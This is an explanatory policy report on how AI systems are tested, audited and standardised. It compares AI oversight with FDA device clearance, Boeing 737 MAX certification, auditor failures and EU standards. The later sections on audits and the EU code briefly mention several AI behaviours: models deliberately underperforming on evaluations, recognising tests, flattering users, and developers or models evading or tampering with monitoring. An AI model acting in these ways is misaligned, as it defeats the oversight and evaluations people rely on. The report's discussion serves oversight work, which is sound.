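Regulators of nanotechnology and genome editing also deal with risks that depend on use. A nanoparticle sealed inside a phone is unlikely to reach anyone's lungs, but a builder may breathe in the same kind of particle when cutting a panel that contains it. A laboratory can measure how often a genome-editing tool cuts DNA in the wrong place, but how much a wrong cut matters depends on whether the DNA belongs to a patient's blood cells, an embryo whose descendants could inherit the change, or a crop that could spread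 to other fields.

In both fields, regulators judge risk largely by application, alongside some testing of the technique itself. Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft says that in AI, good practice is less developed for testing systems than for testing models. Testing each application takes more work, but the testers know who will use the product and what could go wrong. An emphasis on applications also suits companies that sell models, because it moves much of the work to their customers.

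### Singapore's assurance pilot

In 2025 Singapore ran a pilot to test complete AI systems in ordinary organisations. It paired 17 organisations that were using generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*. The applications included an airport's virtual assistant, a tool for screening job candidates, and software that summarises medical reports. Only five of the 17 applications served the public, and 12 of the 17 had a person involved in the process.

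Each organisation first named the risks that mattered most to it. The testers then needed a measure of each risk, a set of inputs, and a way to judge the outputs. Changi Airport worried that its assistant would turn away reasonable questions, so its testers measured the share of refused questions that the assistant should have answered. Changi General Hospital worried that a summary would contain wrong facts or recommend the wrong follow-up, so its testers checked against past records.

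Ready-made benchmarks helped testers check for general risks such as offensive language, but not whether an assistant had correctly used an organisation's own documents. Few organisations had enough past data to test that, so testers often had to create the data themselves. For Tookitaki, which makes software for detecting money laundering, a testing firm took 100 ordinary queries and introduced missing values and wrong numbers to see how the system handled them.

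Judging the answers was also difficult. AI Verify Foundation reports that testers used language models as judges in 14 of the 17 cases and human reviewers in 13, partly to check the automated judges. The foundation concluded that human review alone is too slow for large tests, but that automated judges need careful design and regular comparison with people. It also recommended testing the steps inside a system. In 13 of the applications, software searched a collection of documents before the language model wrote an answer. A wrong answer may come from the search finding the wrong document or from the model misreading the right one, and these faults need different fixes.

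The pilot showed that outside testers can design useful tests for a particular workplace. But the organisations chose the risks themselves and tested only some of them in the time available. A company might not think to test for a risk that mainly affects outsiders.

### Changing a product after approval

A careful local test can become outdated when the product changes. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with this problem in medical software for years.

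Nearly all AI medical devices in the United States reach the market through 510(k) clearance. The maker shows that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale, and usually does not have to run a new trial on patients. This saves time when the older device has good evidence behind it. But the older device may itself have been cleared by comparison with a third that nobody had tested thoroughly. *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* warns that gaps in the evidence can pass from one device to the next in this way. If nothing comparable is on the market, the maker can use the De Novo route, which requires it to show that the device is safe and effective without relying on a comparison.

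A significant change to a medical device normally requires a new submission to the FDA, so a maker may leave its software unchanged even when it could improve it. The FDA's solution is the *predetermined change control plan*, and its current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The maker submits the plan with its original application, describing the changes it intends to make, how it will develop and test them, and their possible risks and benefits. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new submission.

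One example is Fibresolve, a program that examines chest scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, which doctors find hard to tell apart from more than 200 other lung diseases. The FDA authorised the first version in 2024, along with a change control plan. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, some of whom work for the program's maker, IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (2026).

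The first version used only the scan. The update added a second network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If that information is missing, the software reverts to the first version. The plan required the maker to keep the patients used for training separate from those used for testing. The new version also had to meet the original targets of detecting more than 30% of fibrosis cases and correctly clearing more than 80% of other patients, and the maker had to show that neither figure had fallen by more than 10 percentage points.

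Both versions analyzed scans from the same 300 patients, of whom 83 had the disease. The new version detected 37 of the 83 cases, compared with 34 for the old one. It correctly cleared 191 of the other 217 patients, compared with 188. The detection rate rose by 3.6 percentage points, with a margin of error from a 1.2-point drop to a 9.1-point rise. The update passed because even a 1.2-point drop was well within the 10-point drop allowed. The result does not show that the new version is better, since a difference of three patients could easily be due to chance.

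The maker compared the update with the version the FDA originally authorised, which is an important safeguard against gradual decline. If a plan instead allowed each new version's detection rate to be up to 10 points lower than the previous version's, three updates could lower the rate by 30 points without breaking the rule.

Passing these tests did not show that the new version would work equally well in today's hospitals, because the scans came from two centres and were collected between 2005 and 2018. Testing every update on the same patients makes comparisons more precise, but the maker could gradually tune its software to those patients, as AI developers can tune a model to a benchmark.

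### Recalls of AI devices

The FDA's list of AI devices reached 1,614 in September 2026, up from 1,451 a year earlier, according to The Medical Futurist's *The Current State Of Over 1600 FDA-Approved, AI-Based Medical Devices*. None used generative AI or a large language model. IntuitionLabs notes that the FDA does not consider the list complete.

Recalls give some idea of what the clearance process misses. Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025), in *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, found that 60 of 950 devices (6.3%) had been recalled, with 182 recalls in total. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate earlier researchers reported for all 510(k) devices. Wrong diagnoses or measurements were the most common cause. Devices whose makers had reported no clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds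 of a recall, after the researchers adjusted for factors such as company type and medical specialty.

Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, studied 903 devices, of which 43 had a recall. The recall rate was 7.8% for devices without a clinical study and 2.6% for devices with one, but the link between clinical studies and recalls was much less certain once they accounted for other characteristics. The most commonly reported problem among the recalled devices was with how people used them, which affected 12 of the 43. Faults in the software's operation affected 11. Tests of the software alone would probably miss many of the problems with use.

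Recalls are an incomplete measure of failure. A widely used device has more chances to reveal a fault than a rarely used one. *AEGIS* points out that a slow decline in accuracy is not a reportable event in the FDA's database, so it may also go unrecorded.

### Could change control plans work for general-purpose models?

Fibresolve does one job, and its two versions gave different results for only 10 of the 300 patients, so a doctor could examine all ten. But nobody can list every question people might ask a general-purpose model. If a developer retrains one to write better computer code, its medical advice may change too. A change in its manner can also have effects the developer did not expect. In 2025, for example, OpenAI withdrew a ChatGPT update because it flattered users too much.

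The FDA's rules would not allow such a broad plan. In draft guidance for all devices, quoted in King & Spalding's *Predetermined Change Control Plans (PCCPs) for Medical Devices*, the agency asked for "only a few, specific modifications that can be verified and validated". An authorised plan also does not let a maker add new uses or replace the model however it likes, according to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*. The European Union already allows change control plans under its AI Act and may add them to its medical device law. *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation* objects that makers must foresee the changes when they apply, which is often impossible for innovative AI.

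A developer that can't predict the effects of an update could still say in advance which tests it will run, which earlier version it will compare against, and which results would stop the release. This would make a bad result harder to excuse afterwards, but it would not reveal a change in behaviour that none of the tests covered.

The plan is better suited to a system with a narrow purpose. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model to summarise medical reports could keep 500 old reports with summaries that doctors have checked. Whenever the supplier released a new model, the hospital could run it on those reports and switch only if the number of serious errors was no higher than with the model it had first approved. For this to work, the supplier would have to announce its changes and keep the old model available while customers ran their tests.

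### When should a test result expire?

Lee and colleagues suggest that the FDA could issue clearances for a limited time, which would lapse unless the maker supplied confirming evidence. An expiry date is easy to enforce, but the right period is hard to choose, because a year may be unnecessarily short for a device that never changes and too long for a chatbot that changes every month.

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose tying expiry to conditions instead. An audit is an independent party's check of a company's claims and practices, using non-public information. Every audit finding would include the assumptions it depends on, and would lapse automatically when an important one no longer holds. For example, a finding that a model rarely helps with cyberattacks might assume that the company has not given the model new tools or weakened the program that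 screens requests.

They warn that a correct finding can become misleading within days or weeks. They therefore propose that auditors study slow-changing matters, such as a company's safety culture, at regular intervals, and carry out extra reviews after a new release or a serious incident. Automated checks would detect faster changes, such as altered settings. This approach is more precise than a fixed date, but it works only if somebody notices that an assumption has failed. Software can easily detect a new model version, but it may take much longer to discover that people have begun to use a chatbot for medical advice.

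However, if every small change required a full assessment, developers would either delay useful repairs or assess them carelessly. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in 2025, addresses this by letting a developer compare a new model with an earlier one whose risks it has already judged acceptable. The new model counts as "similarly safe" if the developer foresees no materially different way for it to cause serious harm, it scores no higher on relevant quick benchmarks of capability, and no known difference in its design or safeguards is likely to increase the risk. The developer then does not have to bring in outside evaluators.

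This is close to the FDA's test of substantial equivalence and shares some of its weaknesses. Quick benchmarks may miss the ability that makes a new model dangerous, and a model with the same abilities may be more likely to use them harmfully. The comparison is most convincing for a small change to a well-studied model. As with Fibresolve, a developer should compare each new version with the one that received the full assessment, so that small increases in risk cannot add up unnoticed.

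## Who should do the testing?

A company usually knows its product better than anyone else, but it also has the most to lose if the product fails a test. The US aviation regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), deals with this by letting some of a manufacturer's own engineers act on its behalf. Flying became much safer under this system, but the FAA also used it to approve the Boeing 737 MAX. Two of these aircraft crashed within five months of each other, killing 346 people.

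### The Boeing 737 MAX

The MAX updated a 1960s design. Its new engines were larger and sat differently on the wings, which made it less stable in some conditions. To compensate, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). When the nose seemed to be pointing too high, MCAS moved a surface on the tail to push the nose down. The aircraft had two sensors that measured this angle, but MCAS acted on a reading from only one.

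False sensor readings set off MCAS in both crashes, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020). Lion Air flight 610 left Jakarta on 29 October 2018. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots struggled to hold it up, and the aircraft crashed into the sea 13 minutes after takeoff, killing all 189 people on board. Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after leaving Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board.

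Pilots could stop MCAS by using switches that cut the electrical power to the tail surface. The crew of the same Lion Air aircraft had done this the day before, but only after another pilot travelling in the cockpit recognised the problem and told them what to do. The captain didn't mention the switches in the maintenance log, so the next crew had no warning.

Boeing's safety analysis depended on crews reacting quickly, and federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", but Boeing kept its assumptions. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air accidents, reported in 2019 that Boeing's simulator tests had left out the sensor failure, so Boeing had not tested how pilots would cope with MCAS while a failed sensor was setting off several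 other warnings. Most airline pilots did not know that MCAS existed, because Boeing had removed it from their manual with the FAA's permission.

### How the FAA delegates its work

The FAA has delegated some of its work for more than 50 years, because manufacturers' engineers know their aircraft well and the agency has limited staff. Under a scheme introduced in 2005, a large manufacturer chooses employees to check that its designs meet the FAA's rules. Boeing had about 1,500 of these authorised representatives, whom it paid and supervised. The FAA office that oversaw them had about 45 staff, including 24 engineers.

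The representatives were supposed to handle well-understood, low-risk designs, leaving the FAA free to examine anything new or critical to safety. On the MAX, the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks in 2013 and had delegated 79 of 91 by November 2016. An international review found that the FAA at first kept the safety documents about MCAS for itself, then delegated those too.

The House committee found that several representatives knew about the 10-second test and did not tell the FAA, though no rule required them to. Others asked the right questions inside Boeing. In 2015 a representative asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor, and in 2016 a representative questioned whether pilots could cope if MCAS activated repeatedly. Colleagues explained the concerns away, and neither concern reached the FAA. Before 2005, an engineer acting for the FAA dealt regularly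 with a contact at the agency. The new scheme put Boeing managers between them, partly to reduce the number of questions FAA experts had to answer.

The FAA also made mistakes that had little to do with delegation. In March 2016 Boeing redesigned MCAS to give it more power over the tail surface at low speed. FAA test pilots in one office knew about the change, but nobody told the officials in another office who approved removing MCAS from the manual. Replacing Boeing's representatives with FAA staff would not have fixed this lack of communication between offices.

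### Two much-quoted figures

Accounts of the Boeing 737 MAX case often cite a survey of Boeing's authorised representatives and a claim that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft itself. Brundage and colleagues use both to argue for independent audits of AI companies.

Boeing ran the survey in 2016, and a whistleblower gave it to the committee. Of the representatives who responded, 39% perceived "undue pressure" and 29% worried about the consequences of reporting it. Brundage and colleagues describe the 29% as afraid to report safety concerns, which would be more serious.

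The 96% figure is more doubtful. Brundage and colleagues write that Boeing certified 96% of the MAX's parts, but the House committee counts tasks, and its figure is 79 of 91, or 87%. The committee also cites FAA data showing that four American manufacturers approved about 94% of the certification activities for their own aircraft in 2018, and the 96% figure probably comes from a similarly broad statistic. A percentage of tasks gives a seat fitting the same weight as a flight-control system. The FAA delegated work on MCAS, whereas a regulator might safely delegate 96% of the work if it kept the most safety-critical 4% for itself.

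The committee's Democratic staff wrote the report, and Republican members called it "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. That objection applies more to the report's overall conclusion that the industry had captured its regulator than to these numbers, because the count of delegated tasks comes from the Transportation Department's inspector general and the survey comes from Boeing.

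### Delegation since the crashes

Congress tightened the rules in December 2020 with the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. The FAA must now approve each person a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. Before delegating certain findings about a critical system, the agency must also check the manufacturer's assumptions about how people will behave. The Act also strengthened protections for whistleblowers.

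But Congress did not end delegation. In 2025 the FAA renewed Boeing's authority for three years. It also let Boeing's staff resume issuing some of the final safety certificates for individual MAX and 787 aircraft. The FAA had taken over that job in 2019 for the MAX and in 2022 for the 787. At first, Boeing and the FAA were to issue the certificates in alternate weeks.

There is a reasonable case for keeping the system. In the 20 years before the crashes, deaths per passenger in American commercial aviation fell by 95%, even as the FAA delegated more and more. Aviation depends on manufacturers' staff for most of the checking. *The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) argues that AI companies cannot be trusted to test themselves, and wrongly cites aviation as a field that rejects self-attestation by manufacturers. AI developers' internal testers differ from aviation's in that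 no regulator can take the work back from them.

### Outside checkers who failed

An outside tester has a different problem when it is paid by the company it checks. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen audited Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. Brundage and colleagues explain that the consulting put Andersen in a position to audit work it had helped design, and that the firm's internal incentives favoured keeping clients happy.

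Congress responded in 2002 with the Sarbanes–Oxley Act, which restricted the consulting that auditors could sell to their audit clients and created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies. Companies still pay their own auditors, however, and Enron's $25 million audit fee alone would have given its auditor a good reason not to upset the company. The board has also repeatedly criticised audits that follow procedures but risk missing larger problems.

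The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) deceived an outside checker in a simpler way. It filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the medical-grade gel it had declared. To sell them in Europe, it needed a certificate from a notified body, an organisation that a government authorises to check products. PIP hired the German firm TÜV Rheinland. The firm's inspectors announced their visits, and PIP hid the industrial silicone before they arrived. The inspectors examined the company's procedures and paperwork, not the implants. By the time French officials uncovered the fraud in 2010, hundreds of thousands of women had PIP implants.

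In 2017 the European Union's highest court ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to test devices or visit unannounced, though they had to act on evidence of a fault. New EU rules adopted the same year require an unannounced visit at least once every five years.

Paying auditors differently might have made Andersen more willing to challenge Enron, but it would not have helped inspectors find the unapproved silicone in PIP's implants, because the inspectors never tested one.

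### Who tests AI models from outside, and on what terms?

AI testers often have limited access and depend on the companies they test. Brundage and colleagues surveyed the field as of January 2026 and found that a few specialised private groups, including METR, Apollo Research and SecureBio, did much of the work, alongside government institutes in Britain and the United States. All the organisations together probably had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety.

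Most outside testers could only send requests to a model and read its answers, as a customer can. A few also received a version without the usual safeguards, or could read some of the model's written reasoning. They rarely if ever saw the training data or the model's internal numbers. Even ordinary access was unreliable. Developers sometimes allowed too few requests, updated the model halfway through a test, or switched to a weaker version at busy times without telling the testers.

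Testers also rarely got access more than a few weeks before release. They sometimes had only days to test, whereas certifying an aircraft takes many months.

Charitable donations and payments from developers funded most of this testing. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* notes that testers may face a conflict of interest when they sell services to the companies they evaluate. Donations don't fully solve this, because a tester that takes no money from a developer still needs that developer's permission to test its next model before release.

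Developers also had a lot of control over publication. Each one negotiated a confidential contract that determined what the testers could examine and publish. Google DeepMind often mentioned outside testing without naming the testers. Readers of a favourable summary therefore could not know whether a critical finding had been left out. Developers also often refused to promise not to train on the testers' questions, and such training could make those questions less reliable in later tests.

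Outside testing has still been useful. The British and American institutes found safety problems that developers fixed before release. In one case METR read the unredacted version of a company's safety document, so it could tell the public whether the redactions were reasonable. In December 2025 several testing organisations founded the AI Evaluator Forum, which has proposed minimum conditions for their work. Testers would choose their own methods and disclose conflicts of interest, and their pay couldn't depend on the result.

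None of this gives outsiders a say in whether a model is released. Williams and Scurrell point out that companies released, suspended and restored powerful models in mid-2026, and no independent body could contest those decisions.

### Four levels of audit

Brundage and colleagues want independent auditors to examine AI companies as well as their models. An accurate audit of a well-behaved public model can still mislead if the company uses a more dangerous model internally or protects its models badly against theft. They define four "AI Assurance Levels" so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor could have found.

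| Level | Time and estimated cost | What the auditor can examine | Example of a conclusion | What the auditor could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited | Weeks to a few months; $300,000–$600,000 | Several versions of a model, some internal documents | A three-week test found no evidence that the model reliably helps with new kinds of cyberattack | Differences between the documents and actual practice |
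| 2. Moderate | Months; $1 million or more | Part of the model's internal workings, safety records, staff in several departments | The company's own test results are reproducible, and it followed its release rules | Hidden training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| 3. High | Several years; several million dollars a year | All models, training data and safety decisions | The company has no undisclosed training run above an agreed size | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring |
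| 4. Very high | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Everything at level 3, plus computer hardware and surprise inspections | The company kept to agreed limits, even allowing for attempts to cheat | Completely new ways of evading the checks |

At level 1, auditors mostly rely on the company's statements about anything they can't test. At level 2, they repeat some of the company's tests, compare its written policies with what staff say happens, and check that the model they examined is the one customers use. An auditor who read internal test records and interviewed engineers might have found a result like the one from Boeing's 10-second test.

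However, level 2 auditors assume that the company isn't actively deceiving them, so they could miss a fraud like PIP's or Volkswagen's. Only audits at levels 3 and 4 are meant to detect deliberate deception. At level 3, somebody other than the company must pay the auditor. Level 4 audits are meant to be strong enough to verify an agreement between rival countries. Several separately chosen teams would check each other's work.

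In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that level 1 was possible and considered a few existing reviews to be early examples. They expected level 2 to be ready by the middle of that year if companies and auditors invested in standard methods and ways to protect trade secrets. They described level 3 as very difficult and level 4 as infeasible with the technology of the time, but thought both might be ready in 2027 with heavy investment. Level 4 needs, for example, reliable ways to prove which computations a chip has run. They recommended level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

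The levels could prevent a misunderstanding common in accounting, where the public often believes that an audit rules out fraud. If a company says only that it "passed an audit", people could assume the auditor worked at level 4 when it worked at level 1. Several of the paper's co-authors work for organisations, including METR and Apollo Research, that test AI and could benefit from greater demand for audits. The paper acknowledges that its cost estimates are very rough.

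### Comparing the possible testers

| Tester | Expertise | Access | Independence | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | Knows its own model best, but may lack outside specialists | Complete | Weakest | Fastest |
| An auditor the developer pays | Can be high, but few people are qualified | Whatever the contract allows | Weak if the auditor needs the client's future business | Fast once access is agreed |
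| An auditor paid from public funds | Draws on the same small group of people | Needs a legal right or the developer's consent | Stronger, especially if the developer does not choose the auditor | Depends on how quickly the fund appoints auditors |
| A government body | Struggles to match private salaries, but may have secret knowledge of weapons | Potentially the deepest, if the law compels disclosure | Doesn't need clients, but faces political and industry pressure | Often slowest |

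The developer's advantage in expertise over outside testers is smaller than it looks. Williams and Scurrell argue that internal testing teams consist mostly of technically trained adults, who find it hard to anticipate how a ten-year-old or a confused elderly person will use a chatbot. A good outside team would include people who work with such users.

A government body does not need to win clients, but that doesn't guarantee its independence. In a survey of the FAA's safety staff that ended in February 2020, 56% of respondents from the aircraft certification service thought that outside pressure, such as from industry, got in the way of safety decisions. Only a quarter of the safety staff took part, so the true share could be quite different. The FAA also had too few engineers to make full use of its legal power to examine anything about the MAX.

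For such reasons, Brundage and colleagues favour private auditors under public supervision. A public body would set standards, inspect the auditors' work and disqualify bad auditors, much as the accounting board does. They leave open who should pay the auditors. Insurers could, since they lose money if they underestimate a risk. The money could also come from a fund run by a regulator or from a levy on the industry.

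They note that there is little evidence on which arrangement works best, but one experiment is encouraging. The economist Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) studied pollution audits of factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Under the usual system, in which each factory chose and paid its auditor, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit for particles in smoke. The true figure was 59%. The researchers then randomly assigned auditors to some of the factories, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other people repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory was within the limit, and the factories went on to pollute less.

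Because the researchers changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from changing who paid the auditors. It is also much easier to repeat a smoke measurement than a judgement about whether a model is dangerous. But the full set of changes could be copied in AI. Developers would keep running most of the tests, since they can do it fastest. An auditor whom they neither chose nor paid directly would repeat a sample of those tests and add some of its own. If this cost $1 million, which is Brundage and colleagues' estimate for a level 2 audit, a developer with $500 million in annual revenue would spend about 0.2% of it on the audit.

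### The Illinois audit requirement

In July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require independent audits of large frontier developers, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). The audits must be annual, starting in 2028.

A yearly audit could be a three-week test of one model or a six-month examination of a company's records, and the two would justify very different conclusions. The choice of auditor also matters, because developers who can choose and pay their own may prefer firms that are easy to satisfy, as the Gujarat factories apparently did.

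Illinois will also need enough qualified auditors. Brundage and colleagues thought existing organisations, with help from related professions, could probably provide broad coverage at the lower levels. These organisations could not have met demand if every frontier developer had asked for an audit at the highest level.

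## What do shared standards add, and which exist for AI?

An auditor needs something to check a company against. This can be a *standard*, a document that sets out an agreed way to make, test or manage something. Financial auditors have published accounting rules, but Brundage and colleagues describe even the standards for how AI companies should work with outside assessors as "nascent". Much of Europe's product safety law depends on standards, and the European Union has extended this approach to AI. Toy safety law is a simple example of the approach.

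### From a safety law to a CE mark

European law requires toys for children under three, and any parts that come off them, to be too big to swallow or inhale. This is an *essential requirement*. It states what the maker must achieve, but not how to check it.

A standards body writes the test method. Under the European toy standard, EN 71, a tester drops the toy, twists and pulls its parts, and puts any piece that comes off into a cylinder 31.7 millimetres wide, about the width of a small child's throat. If the piece fits entirely inside, the toy fails. Two laboratories that follow these steps should reach the same result.

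The European Commission's *General FAQ* on AI standards explains how such a method gains legal force. The Commission asks a recognised standards body for a standard that covers particular legal requirements, and experts from industry, universities and civil society draft it. The Commission then checks the finished standard against the law and, if it meets those requirements, publishes a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal.

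From then on, authorities must presume that a product made to this *harmonised standard* meets the requirements the standard covers. Lawyers call this the *presumption of conformity*. A maker may use another method but must show that it satisfies the law. If an authority doubts a product that follows the standard, the authority must prove the fault.

The maker then signs a declaration and puts the letters CE on the toy. The mark doesn't mean that an official has examined the toy. If harmonised standards cover all the toy's risks and the maker has followed them, it can do the checks itself. Otherwise it must send a sample to a notified body, the kind of outside checker that PIP deceived about its breast implants. For many riskier products, including implants, the law requires a notified body even when the maker has followed every standard.

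### High-risk AI systems

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, uses this approach for *high-risk* systems. These include software that ranks job applicants, assesses whether people can repay a loan or helps run an electricity grid. They also include AI that keeps people safe in a product covered by its own safety law, such as a lift.

The Act, for example, requires high-risk systems to have an "appropriate" level of accuracy, but it doesn't specify what level is appropriate for ranking job applicants or how to measure it. The Commission asked two standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to fill such gaps in ten areas, including accuracy, data quality, human oversight, cybersecurity and risk management. Their joint committee on AI, JTC 21, is writing the standards.

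Most companies that make stand-alone high-risk systems will assess their own products, with or without a standard. A company that sells hiring software must therefore decide what "appropriate" accuracy means until a standard defines it. For certain biometric systems, such as face recognition, the company may assess its own product only if it has fully applied harmonised standards. Otherwise, a notified body must do the assessment.

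### Late standards and later deadlines

The Commission originally wanted the standards by April 2025. In 2024, researchers at the JRC, the Commission's research centre, reported that the work was going more slowly than expected. Committee members had often struggled to agree on which standards to write and what each should cover.

In October 2025 the standards bodies shortened their approval process. A draft normally goes through an *enquiry*, in which national members vote and others can comment, and then a second, formal vote. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) explains that a draft that passed the enquiry could skip the formal vote, and the committee would deal with the enquiry comments in the next version. The standards bodies called the measure "exceptional and temporary", but it means a standard can gain legal force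 before the committee has addressed the objections to it.

The first standard to support the Act appeared in July 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026), it covers *quality management*, or how a company organises its work, controls changes and keeps records throughout a system's life. On 19 October, the Commission announced that it had published the standard's reference in the Official Journal, as reported in Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada*. A quality management standard can require a company to test its products and record the results, but it doesn't specify how to measure, for example, the accuracy of hiring software.

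Other standards are further behind. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) and *prEN 18229-1* were both still drafts open for enquiry in May 2026. The second covers logging, the automatic records that a system keeps of its own operation, and is listed for publication on 30 May 2027.

The EU responded by postponing the rules. The duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, which were due to apply from 2 August 2026, will now apply from 2 December 2027. The duties for AI built into regulated products will apply from 2 August 2028. The law firm CMS names delayed standards as one of the reasons, along with late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, the amending law came into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the old deadline.

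The new timetable is still tight. The Commission took nearly three months to publish the reference to the first standard. If the logging standard appears on schedule and the Commission takes as long to publish its reference, companies will gain the presumption of conformity in late August 2027, about three months before the duties begin. They can prepare from the draft but may have to redo some work if it changes.

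### The code of practice for general-purpose models

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT. Developers of these models have had duties since August 2025. Those with the most capable models must also evaluate them and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks large enough to affect society widely. No harmonised standard covers this work. Developers can instead follow a voluntary code of practice, which outside experts drafted and the Commission endorsed in 2025. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, while Meta refused.

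A developer can cite the code as evidence that it complies with the Act, but following the code does not create a presumption of conformity. The Commission can still find that a developer who signed the code has broken the law.

The safety part of the code requires developers to consider four risks in particular: help making chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control over AI. Evaluations must be scientifically sound and reproducible, and their results must hold outside the test conditions. Testers must try as hard to bring out a model's abilities as a realistic attacker would, and must guard against a model that deliberately underperforms. The code also calls for independent outside evaluators, unless the model is similar enough to one already judged safe or the developer has searched for qualified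 evaluators and found none.

Developers must report their results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules. For each relevant evaluation, they must include at least five randomly chosen examples of the model's inputs and outputs. Officials can then check whether answers scored as harmless were in fact harmless.

These demands address several weaknesses of current evaluations, including models' ability to recognise tests. But they are closer to a general requirement, like the law on small toy parts, than to a specific test, like the cylinder. Two developers could follow the code carefully but use different virology questions and mark them differently, so their published scores would not be comparable.

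The code also covers who is responsible for risk inside the company. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) identifies four roles: overseeing risks, owning them, supporting and monitoring their management, and providing assurance that the management works. It relates these requirements to good practice in other safety-critical industries. This division should make it less likely that a manager with a launch date is the only person judging a bad test result.

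### Standards for the tests themselves

Most of the new work on AI test standards concerns vocabulary, planning and reporting. NIST, the American standards institute, published its *Outline* for a general standard in 2025. The *Outline* treats testing as one method of evaluation and separates two kinds of evaluation that people often mix up. *Verification* checks a system against its specification, and *validation* checks whether it suits a particular use.

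The distinction between verification and validation matters to buyers. Suppose a hospital orders software that must transcribe at least 95% of a doctor's words correctly. The software could reach 96% and pass verification, but fail validation because many of the words it gets wrong are drug names.

NIST decided not to prescribe test methods, because it considers them too changeable to standardise in detail. Its outline also warns that some properties of AI systems can't be evaluated as rigorously as high-stakes uses require. NIST plans to give its full draft to an industry-led American committee, which may propose it to ISO and IEC, the main international standards bodies. From then on, NIST would have no more say than an ordinary contributor.

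A second NIST draft, from January 2026, recommends practices for automated benchmark tests of language models. They cover choosing a benchmark that fits the purpose, running it, and analysing and reporting the results. The draft is closer to a laboratory manual, but the tester still chooses the benchmark and decides what score is good enough.

ISO and IEC have published more exact methods for narrower kinds of AI. Their 2022 specification TS 4213 covers how to measure the performance of a *classifier*, a program that sorts inputs into categories such as healthy and diseased. This is easier to standardise than a chatbot evaluation, because each input has a correct category and a tester can count the mistakes. A 2025 document, TS 42119-2, explains how to apply established software-testing standards to AI systems. ISO/IEC 42001, from 2023, is better known, but it concerns how an organisation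 manages AI. The Commission found that the standard's goals did not match the AI Act's rules on quality management, so it requested a new European standard.

The AI Evaluator Forum's first standard, AEF-1, sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in outside assessments. If an assessment met these conditions, readers can be more confident that the developer didn't control it, but not that the test was a good one.

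### Is it too early to fix test methods?

Shared methods would help small companies most. Amanda Craig Deckard of Microsoft argues that standardisation could do more than anything else to increase testing capacity, because many organisations can't afford to develop methods but could use ready-made ones. Experts in medical devices and cybersecurity told Microsoft much the same about small firms in their fields. A five-person company that makes hiring software could follow a published procedure instead of paying consultants to develop one.

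Buyers and courts would benefit too. A hospital could name a standard in its contract and compare rival products that had passed the same test. If a system harmed someone, a court could ask whether the developer had done what the standard required. If the standard were weak, though, a careless developer could use it as a defence.

The main argument for waiting is that a test can go out of date faster than a committee can standardise it. OpenAI abandoned the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified 18 months after releasing it. The European logging standard is due to take a year just to get from enquiry to publication. If a committee had adopted SWE-bench Verified at once, the resulting standard might have appeared around the time OpenAI stopped trusting the benchmark. If that standard had been harmonised, authorities would have had to presume that products that passed with memorised answers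 met the law until the Commission withdrew the reference to the standard.

Large companies may also have too much influence on what a standard requires. They employ many of the people who understand the technology, and can pay them to spend years in committee meetings. Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, counted 143 members of JTC 21 in January 2025, 55% of whom worked for companies or consultancies. Outsiders have some ways to take part. ETUC (2025), the European trade union confederation, explains that anyone affected in a member country can comment on a draft during its enquiry. One EU programme has also given over €7 million to more than 900 European experts who work on digital standards, but that averages roughly €8,000 each, which would not pay for much of an expert's time.

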